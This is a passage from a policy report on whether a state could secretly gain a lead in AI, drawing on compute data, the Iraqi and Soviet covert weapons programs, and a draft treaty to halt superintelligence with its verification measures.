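The two-thirds figure rests on incomplete data. Barnett's table gives hardware speeds for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 15 of those 23 needed 16 H100s or fewer. None of the eight innovations from 2024 has a hardware figure, and seven of them used more than 10^22 operations, which would take 16 H100s at least 18 days. The finding therefore describes innovations up to 2023 better than more recent ones.

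Barnett acknowledges several other limits:

- He counted only the experiments in published papers, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work that tested the ideas on larger models.
- He could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.
- He left out methods applied after the main training run, including the reinforcement learning that improves a model's reasoning.

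These omissions probably make innovation appear to need less computing power than it does. But researchers with few chips might design experiments that use less of it, so a secret team wouldn't necessarily need as much as past researchers used.

Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is far more than GCHQ's mathematicians needed, but a site of that size would still be easy to hide.

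### Whether an idea must be proved at scale

A method that works on a small model may fail or lose its advantage on a large one, and a method that looks unimpressive in a small test may be extremely valuable at the frontier. If researchers can learn how a method performs at scale only by training large models, a secret program will need the kind of data center that outsiders can detect.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this argument. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time and in combination, and found that most of them helped only a little. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training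 less than ten times as efficient at small scale.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extrapolated to the much larger models of 2023, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that a small secret team could discover an architecture as important as the Transformer and underestimate it, because its advantage would be smaller at the scale they could test.

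But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. The team trained a series of small models and extrapolated the trend to large scale. A secret program could do the same, which may let it get around the obstacle the study describes.

Such extrapolations can go wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers ran experiments to work out how developers should divide extra compute between larger models and more data. They recommended too little data, partly because their experiments were too small. Google DeepMind corrected the mistake in 2022 with its Chinchilla experiments, which used about 10^23 operations by Barnett's estimate. A thousand H100s could now do that many in three days, so a state could secretly repeat experiments that were very expensive at the time.

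However, as frontier training runs grow, a test must also be larger to be convincing. The earlier extrapolation put the largest training runs of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. If a test at a thousandth of that scale is convincing enough, 1,000 H100s could finish it in 72 days. The same chips would need almost 200 years for a full-scale test.

Economists have also tried to measure whether researchers can make up for missing chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace compute with researchers. A value above 1 means the two are good substitutes, and a value near 0 means extra researchers are almost useless without extra compute.

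The estimate was 2.58 when Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute equally, but about zero when they counted how many experiments a lab could run near the scale of its largest models. They had only 27 yearly observations and, with little direct data on research compute, assumed that every lab used a third as much for research as for training. Their results can't settle the question, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats a shortage of compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck.

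### What a secret method could do for a state

A better method multiplies the value of the chips a program already has. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve. If a state's methods were *t* years ahead of everyone else's, each of its operations would be worth about 3^*t* of theirs. To match a rival's training run, it would need a lead of

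$$t = \frac{\log(\text{rival's compute} / \text{state's compute})}{\log 3}$$

The table applies this to a rival run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Lead in methods needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.0 years |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.8 years |

A lead as long as Cocks's would be enough for the largest of these clusters but not for the other two. Even that is probably optimistic, because the threefold rate combines many separate improvements. The state would have to be years ahead in its methods as a whole, whereas GCHQ was ahead in a few ideas. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a small cluster would also gain less from a good method than a large cluster would.

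The state would have to outdo the labs' unpublished methods too. GCHQ's rivals were a handful of academics, but thousands of people now work on AI at the leading companies, and they often change jobs. They would probably rediscover a useful idea faster than those academics did, or the state's own researchers might leak it. A state would at least be less likely than GCHQ to neglect its discovery, since any AI program could immediately use a cheaper way to train models.

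Secret research alone is therefore more likely to produce a narrow lead than a general one. A specialized model for finding software flaws might need only a good idea and a few hundred chips. For a general lead, the state would need both much better methods and a large hidden cluster, though not as large as one would estimate from chip counts alone.

Secret methods also weaken rules triggered by training compute. An experiment that uses 10^22 operations is a thousand times below the EU's threshold and ten thousand times below California's, so a discovery made that way would trigger neither law. If the new method were ten times as efficient, a developer could use just under 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that normally takes almost 10^26. The model would avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and regulators wouldn't know that their threshold was out of date.

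The thresholds would still work for large labs, which usually combine a better method with as much compute as they can buy, but not for a developer that wanted to stay small and unnoticed. Regulators could lower the thresholds as published methods improve, but they can't adjust for a method they don't know about. Capability tests would avoid this problem only if the tester had access to the model. An international limit on training compute would have the same weakness as the thresholds, which is one reason some treaty advocates also want to restrict research.

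## Secret weapons programs under treaties in Iraq and the Soviet Union

Iraq and the Soviet Union each ran a secret weapons program while party to a treaty that banned it. In the 1980s Iraq tried to build a nuclear bomb, partly at a research center that international inspectors visited twice a year. The inspectors normally saw only what Iraq had declared. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, which had no inspectors, and then expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Rules for known AI labs also depend heavily on what developers declare, and no outside body inspects state AI programs.

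### How inspectors checked Iraq before 1991

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those countries must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. The agency calls these checks safeguards.

On paper, the IAEA had the right and the duty to cover all nuclear material in a country. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that in practice inspectors checked whether a country's declaration was *correct* (everything on the list was where it should be) but paid little attention to whether it was *complete* (nothing was missing from the list).

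The standard agreement made undeclared work hard to find:

- On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities.
- A country had to describe a new facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could legally build almost the whole plant in secret.
- Inspectors didn't track uranium until it was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, which means raising the share of the isotope that bombs need.
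- Countries didn't have to report factories for enrichment equipment, research that used no nuclear material, or exports of specialized machinery.

The IAEA could also ask for a special inspection of other places. But it came to see such requests as confrontational, and its director thought he needed a compelling case before making one. Up to 1993, the IAEA had carried out only one special inspection, in Romania, at the government's request.

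Iraq had declared two research reactors and a small fuel laboratory at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspections, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that inspectors had seen only these and a storage building, which together took up not much more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists had been separating plutonium, processing uranium and testing enrichment equipment.

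The bigger plants were elsewhere in the country. When the Gulf War began in 1991, several were nearly complete but didn't yet contain nuclear material, so Iraq had no firm duty to report them. The inspectors' reports on the declared reactors were accurate but provided no evidence about the rest of the program.

### What inspectors found after the Gulf War

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear program and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq first replied that it had no material usable in weapons. The first inspectors arrived in May 1991 and found bombed buildings that Iraqis had stripped of equipment. At Tuwaitha, someone had damaged some of the buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the work done there.

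Tarmiya, another suspected site, provided a better clue. Its wiring could carry a huge electrical load, which made no sense for the transformer factory Iraq claimed it was.

Foreign intelligence officials had told the team to look for gas centrifuges at Tarmiya, but Iraq was using calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with enormous magnets. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and later abandoned them for a better method. American experts who had worked on calutrons examined the team's photographs. Thorne criticizes people who dismissed calutrons as obsolete, because a government that doesn't mind the expense can still use them. Analysts looking for a secret AI program could make a similar mistake if they looked only for the newest Nvidia chips.

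The second team spent late June looking for the magnets. Guards kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived without warning at another camp. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron equipment. On July 7 Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and to separating plutonium, of which it had made six grams.

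Accounts differ on how much uranium was outside the safeguards. Thorne writes that Iraq had never reported nearly 400 tonnes, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq had properly declared the ore it bought from Niger and Portugal, and that it secretly produced more than 100 tons at home. The figures may not cover the same material, since the smaller one counts only domestic ore concentrate.

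Iraq kept hiding information from inspectors who could go anywhere. It claimed that its centrifuge work had taken place at Tuwaitha. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, fled the country. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) describes how Iraq hurried to make new declarations before he could talk. It took four years of intrusive inspection and Kamel's defection for the IAEA to confirm its long-held belief that the centrifuge program had been in Rashdiya, a suburb of Baghdad.

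Rosenthal and colleagues report that before the war, some foreign governments were intercepting equipment bound for Iraq's centrifuge program, and at least one suspected Tarmiya. But none gave the IAEA evidence about a specific site, perhaps because the purchases didn't reveal where in Iraq the equipment was going. Even a tip about Tarmiya might not have justified a special inspection. Baute, who later directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the whole international community for assuming that countries that had signed the treaty would comply with it.

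### The repair, and the opposite mistake

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their safeguards. It made three main changes.

Countries that adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol must declare much more, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as well as research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and exports of specialized nuclear goods. The IAEA can compare these declarations with satellite images, other countries' export reports and foreign intelligence, which makes false ones easier to catch. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis, argues that this makes the early stages of a weapons program substantially harder to hide.

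Inspectors can also enter any building on a nuclear site. With that access in place, Iraq could not have used most of Tuwaitha unseen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the notice period is at least two hours for certain inspections of declared facilities, or less in exceptional cases, and at least 24 hours for a location the country hasn't declared.

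The third change was wider use of environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory analyzes single particles from the cloth. Even after a thorough cleaning, a few specks of highly enriched uranium in a building declared to handle only natural uranium would show that the declaration was false. The IAEA first used the technique in Iraq in 1991. In 1995 its board accepted sampling in places inspectors could already visit, and the protocol extended it to other places, according to IAEA's *Strengthening measures*.

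Sampling had already helped the IAEA catch a false declaration by North Korea. In 1992 North Korea claimed to have separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's samples indicated that there had been several. American satellite images also showed two disguised structures that looked like stores for radioactive waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. The Security Council could not make it comply, and the program continued despite the IAEA's discovery.

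The protocol applies only to countries that have adopted it, and in March 2009 Iran, Brazil and Egypt were among those that hadn't. Its list of exports that countries must report omits dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. A former head of the IAEA's safeguards department argued in a study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment that inspectors sometimes need more authority than even the protocol gives them.

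Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that safeguards with the protocol have had no known major failure, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. That is encouraging, but an undiscovered program would not appear in this record or in the labs' reports on state hackers.

The outside world missed a real Iraqi weapons program in the 1980s and later believed in one that didn't exist. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned only in November 2002. Baute recalls that, without inspectors on the ground, people accepted the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence, and that satellite images could not show whether nuclear work was going on. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted phone calls to the Security Council and showed it photographs of Iraqi facilities. Mohamed ElBaradei,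 then head of the IAEA, describes the presentation in his memoir, *The Age of Deception*.

ElBaradei told the Council on March 7 that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program after 247 inspections at 147 sites, though he wanted more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later, and their own search teams found nothing to contradict him. This false alarm did far more harm than the missile gap had. Because Iraq had lied before, it was easy to take a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. The US Air Force had reasoned the same way about Soviet missiles. The inspectors were right in 2003 because they could check suspicious places in person and compare them with the detailed records they had compiled in the 1990s.

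### Biopreparat and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. It created no body to carry out inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter with that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

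The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) concludes that sometime between 1969 and 1971, shortly before signing the ban, the leadership decided to start a much larger program based on genetic engineering. Most of the official documents are still secret, so this account relies largely on scientists who later talked, few of whom knew how their superiors had made the decision.

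Those scientists gave much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the top Communist Party body. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and he apparently thought the quickest way to get money for it was to promise weapons. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas doesn't know whether the quotation is genuine. Several of the scientists thought Ovchinnikov cared little about the weapons themselves.

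According to Zilinskas, a top-secret edict in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organization that did much of the research. A second edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The civilian work provided good cover because a laboratory can use the same equipment to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

The usual figures for the program's size come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, who moved to the United States in 1992. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports his estimates:

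| Part of the program | People |
|---|---|
| Biopreparat | about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers |
| Military institutes | about 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | about 10,000 |
| Whole program, including other bodies | about 70,000 |

The same article counts 47 nonmilitary facilities, while Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, puts Biopreparat's network at more than 40 sites. Alibek was in a good position to know, but no Russian archive is open to confirm the numbers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that only 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, so a group much smaller than the full staff may have done the most sensitive work.

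Soviet leaders classified their biological weapons program even more highly than their nuclear weapons, because it was about to become illegal. Very few generals knew of it. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners about military strategy, and Zilinskas found that the words "biology" and "biological" did not appear in the two volumes of results. Some of those planners probably knew and kept quiet, but compartmentalization may have kept many of them from ever learning of the program.

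The Soviet Union also distrusted the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the US program in November 1969, and reporters watched the army destroy its stocks. In August 1972 Soviet officials toured a former weapons facility that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the US program continued in secret. Zilinskas thinks supporters of the Soviet program argued that the United States had merely moved its research to universities and private companies.

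This belief was false, and some who spread it probably knew that. But it was very hard to disprove, because American universities and companies were doing advanced biology. Any government that gives up secret AI work will have the same difficulty while private labs on its territory keep training powerful models.

### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and the admission

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1988, two Soviet doctors presented that explanation in the United States and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. The American scientists who met them, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, they went to the city to look for it.

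Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied on autopsy notes, gravestones, interviews with families and a government list of 68 dead people whose relatives had received compensation. It mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, which began at Compound 19, a military biology facility. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, the farthest about 50 kilometers away.

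The dates also fitted a release from Compound 19. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes next to the compound, starting on April 2. The wind blew along the line of cases that day, but fewer than 2% of weather readings for the rest of April showed wind from that direction. Bad meat would not have caused cases along the wind's path, so the team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in the exhaust system.

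Estimates of the death toll have fallen sharply. Early Western press reports put it at about a thousand, according to the National Security Archive, a research library. Meselson and colleagues listed 66 deaths, after finding that three people on the government list may not have had anthrax and adding an unidentified man. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) gives at least 68.

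American intelligence agencies had suspected the facility before the accident. After press reports appeared in early 1980, they went back to their satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. That March, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee wrote in its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* that the site had "long been suspected" of weapons research, and saw a high probability that the Soviets still had an active program there. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but found too little evidence of current production.

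They were right about the site but had little idea of the program's scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, and other accounts date it to October. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Internal documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the program as Britain and the United States protested.

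In May 1992, a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief when the outbreak occurred in 1979. In 1992 he also publicly acknowledged that the program had broken the convention, and he ordered it to stop. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since claimed that the program was purely defensive. Zilinskas believes parts of it survive but can't be sure because the military institutes are closed to outsiders.

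### Declared sites and known labs

Rules for AI labs closely resemble the old nuclear safeguards. California asks companies to report on their own models, as Iraq reported its own uranium, and neither set of reports covers developers that nobody has declared. Checks can also start late under both systems. Iraq could finish a plant before describing it to the IAEA, and an American lab that volunteers a model for classified testing may have been using it internally for months.

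As Iraq did at Tuwaitha, a government could run a secret program at a site that inspectors already visit. Inside an AI company, it could use a separate computing cluster and staff with security clearances. Outside evaluators who see only the models the company shows them would miss the program, even if they were in the same building. One possible remedy, modeled on the Additional Protocol, is to require access to every cluster on the site.

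Iraq's case differs from a secret AI lead because Iraq had promised not to build a bomb, so its secret plants were a violation that the Security Council could act on. Governments have made no such promise about advanced AI, and a state that secretly overtook the labs would usually not be breaking any agreement. No international inspector has the right to ask for a special inspection of a data center, even if it looks suspicious.

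Biopreparat is the standard example of how a treaty can restrain only those who keep it, because the Soviet Union sped up its biological weapons work after the United States stopped. But Nixon had ended the American program more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, partly because his officials thought the weapons had little military use, so the United States gave up something it didn't much want. An unverified agreement on AI would be a harder test of restraint, because governments expect the technology to be extremely valuable, and a government that complied would lose much more if its rival cheated.

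A secret AI program would be easier to find than Biopreparat in some ways and harder in others, as the table shows.

| Possible clue | Iraq | Biopreparat | Secret AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual purchases | Specialized machinery from abroad | Laboratory equipment with ordinary civilian uses | Many advanced chips, the same ones companies buy |
| Electricity | Huge load at Tarmiya | No known clue | Large for frontier training, small for a narrow model |
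| Physical traces | Particles of processed uranium | Anthrax in victims' bodies | None from training a model |
| Equipment with an obvious purpose | Calutron magnets | Little, apart from weapons and test sites | Little, since the same chips can serve customers |
| People who talked | Hussein Kamel | Pasechnik and Alibek | Staff, but perhaps far fewer of them |

AI is more like nuclear weapons in its inputs, since an inspector could notice the electrical load of a large hidden cluster, as the first team noticed the wiring at Tarmiya. But it is more like biological weapons in how hard it is to tell what the equipment is for. The inspectors knew what they had found once they photographed the magnets, whereas a rack of chips looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a model to attack power stations.

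The biggest difference may be the lack of physical traces. Iraq buried magnets in the desert and still couldn't remove every particle of uranium. An AI developer could copy the weights to another site, erase the training records and return the chips to ordinary users before inspectors arrived, and swabbing the site would reveal nothing. Baker suggests designing chips with mechanisms that let inspectors check how owners have used them. He thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, but only after more research and with regular inspections for tampering. A covert project could still use smuggled or older chips that lack the mechanism.

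Inspectors would then depend more on people. Biopreparat offers a very rough idea of how often insiders come forward. If it had 9,000 scientists and engineers for the 15 years before Pasechnik left, it produced one known defector in 135,000 person-years. A secret AI program with 1,000 staff and the same rate would have, over five years, a chance of about

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 5}{9{,}000 \times 15} \approx 4\%$$

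of losing someone to a foreign government. If Biopreparat grew steadily and averaged only half that many scientists, the chance rises to about 7%. One defector is a tiny sample, and the Soviet Union made it exceptionally hard for scientists to leave or talk to foreigners. AI researchers in a more open country could resign, move abroad or call a reporter, so the true rate there might be many times higher. In a closed country it might not be, and treaty inspectors who waited for a defector could wait a very long time.

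## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and the problem of covert projects

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, inspects AI chips and restricts research. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the draft includes detailed provisions for catching countries that cheat. These provisions could seriously slow a country that is behind and tries to catch up in secret, but they would do much less about a country that was secretly ahead when it signed.

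### What the draft would ban and inspect

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

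The ban applies to training compute above a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, or a hundredth of California's. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more capability from each operation. Developers couldn't fit more training under the limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, since each 8-bit operation would count in full.

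Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. It would give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' types, locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, but they would need approval to move them, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At a fast but realistic speed, 16 H100s would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

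Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make AI chips and the memory those chips use. Members would normally not sell chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join.

The declared chips could keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the work an owner had declared. They could also require slower connections between chips, because training moves much more data between chips than running a model does. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

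The draft lets the technical body give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive data centers, such as those at military and intelligence sites, and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues explain that some agencies may not want any monitoring. Governments might refuse to sign without this concession, but a secret state program would most likely be at one of these sites.

The draft restricts research as well as chips because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below a single chip after three years to give the same protection. The treaty would restrict work on more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, on better AI chips, and on methods that spread a training run over many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

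A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If it persisted, other members could disable its data centers. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The Council's proactive decisions would require consensus. If approving a challenge inspection counts as a proactive decision, either country could veto an inspection of itself, and negotiators would need to change that.

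### The drafters' answer to the charge of cheating

A common objection is that China, or any other country with something to gain, would sign the treaty and then build superintelligence in secret. One of the MIRI researchers behind the draft answers that inspectors could find most of the chips and that fear of punishment would deter most cheating. The researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. For example, a country might hide chips before the treaty took effect, or buy up gaming chips and modify them. The number should shrink as chips wear out, though the researcher knows of no good estimate of how quickly.

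The guess amounts to between 0.05% and 2.5% of today's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Even at the pessimistic end, inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of the world's AI computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million H100-equivalents to remain untraced, twice the top of the MIRI range, but they were considering researchers who work from public data. Treaty inspectors could demand sales records and enter buildings, so they should do better, at least where the local government helped them.

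The deterrence argument depends on what leaders believe. The MIRI researcher argues that if leaders thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would accept very intrusive inspections and be willing to destroy the data centers of a country that refused inspection. But a leader who thought his own scientists could control superintelligence would see a secret program as a chance to win. The threat to destroy data centers also works only if their locations are known, and the two countries most able to cheat both have nuclear weapons.

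Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty might fail. They expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A false rumor of a covert project could force the same choice.

### Several ways to check the same promise

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how to verify AI agreements but does not endorse a halt. In its account, inspectors have to confirm both that declared uses of AI chips are what the owner claims and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one fails, the others may still catch a violation. The last column of the table covers how each layer would work against an undeclared site.

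| Layer | How it works | Use against an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Chips keep a secure record of their own activity | Little, if the site uses older or altered chips |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips | None, since someone has to install them |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work accounts for a chip's time | None, for the same reason |
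| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Good, if someone comes forward |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some, if inspectors know whom to ask |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Good, but hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, and they are also the ones that could find a hidden site. The most precise methods would therefore apply mainly to chips inspectors already knew about.

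In MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centers, which may be hard to find. Better methods of distributed training could also let a violator use many small sites instead of one large one. They think inspectors could start counting chips in known data centers immediately, but that most of the other methods need years of research.

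The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published its own report on verification in July 2025, the same month as Baker and colleagues' report. The MIRI draft cites both, along with the 2024 report, in support of its plan to locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. The teams overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups. Miles Brundage worked on both July reports, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, contributed to the Oxford one.

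### How to verify a ban on research

A research project can be harder to detect than chips, which are physical objects, because it may consist of a few people and some code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban on such projects. Eight are aimed at covert projects, 12 at organizations that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI, and five at declared chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

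Declared organizations would be fairly easy to watch. Inspectors could have an AI system read all their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Full-time auditors could work in the organizations' offices, as government inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant. Inspectors could also review the code for large training runs. If a run used a method that nobody had published before the treaty, somebody had probably done forbidden research. A covert project therefore could not test its discoveries on the world's biggest clusters without revealing itself.

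Scher puts the most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to uncover covert projects. He suggests paying whistleblowers and offering their families asylum. An American program that rewards people for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for an illegal project and see who accepts. International inspectors could also conduct searches at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows countries to request such searches, but none ever has.

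Scher calls secret data centers the hardest problem. Barnett's study suggests that much of the research needs only a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. He still expects a ban to have a large effect, because most people obey the law and investors would leave the field. He informally estimates that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. But a government that ordered its own scientists to continue would have no reason to prosecute them, so the estimate is of little use for judging secret state programs.

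Covert projects also become harder to detect as AI takes over more of the research. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. If AI systems could do the work instead, a covert project would need chips but hardly any experts, so fewer people could defect or blow the whistle. By the rough estimate based on Biopreparat, cutting a project's staff from 1,000 to 50 would lower its chance of a defection within five years from 4% to about 0.2%.

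### A lead gained before signing

If a country's intelligence service had secretly trained a model well ahead of anything the labs have, the country could sign the treaty and keep the model while obeying nearly all the rules.

The training is over, so the service no longer needs its large cluster. It can erase the records and declare the site as an ordinary government data center. Inspectors find that the chip count matches the register and see no illegal training. The register lists only chips, so it doesn't show what models were trained on them before the treaty.

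The service then copies the weights to 16 H100s in another building, a set small enough to stay outside the monitoring system. Together, those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so a secret model of that size would fit easily. The service could legally run a copy there, provided the model wasn't a superintelligence and the service didn't use it for forbidden research. Inspectors would have no routine way to check either condition.

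Interviews might not expose the program either. Scher proposes asking researchers whether they did restricted research after the ban took effect. Someone who had helped build the model beforehand could truthfully answer no.

Meanwhile, the treaty would stop everyone else from catching up. Say the secret model took 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as Grok 4. To train an equally capable model within the limit of 10^24, the labs would need methods 5,000 times as efficient. At the old rate of improvement, this would take

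$$\frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 3} \approx 7.8 \text{ years}$$

If the ban cut the rate to a tenth, it would take 78 years. Without a treaty, the labs could use more chips and might overtake the secret model within a year or two. The treaty would therefore make a temporary lead last, and the countries that had lost out wouldn't know it.

Scher and colleagues recognize part of this danger. They argue that governments must halt development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control how people used it. They think that large secret state facilities "likely don't exist today". The evidence on chips supports this claim better for China than for the United States. They made this judgment in 2025, and they warn that it may not hold as governments realize what superintelligence could do for them.

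Negotiators could reduce the problem by establishing a baseline. When it signed, each country would declare its most capable models, including those of its military and intelligence services, and let a joint team test them. If a country later did something that none of its declared models could do, the others would have grounds for a challenge inspection. Countries could also hand over usage records for their largest clusters from the two years before signing, so that others could ask about gaps, such as four months unaccounted for on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

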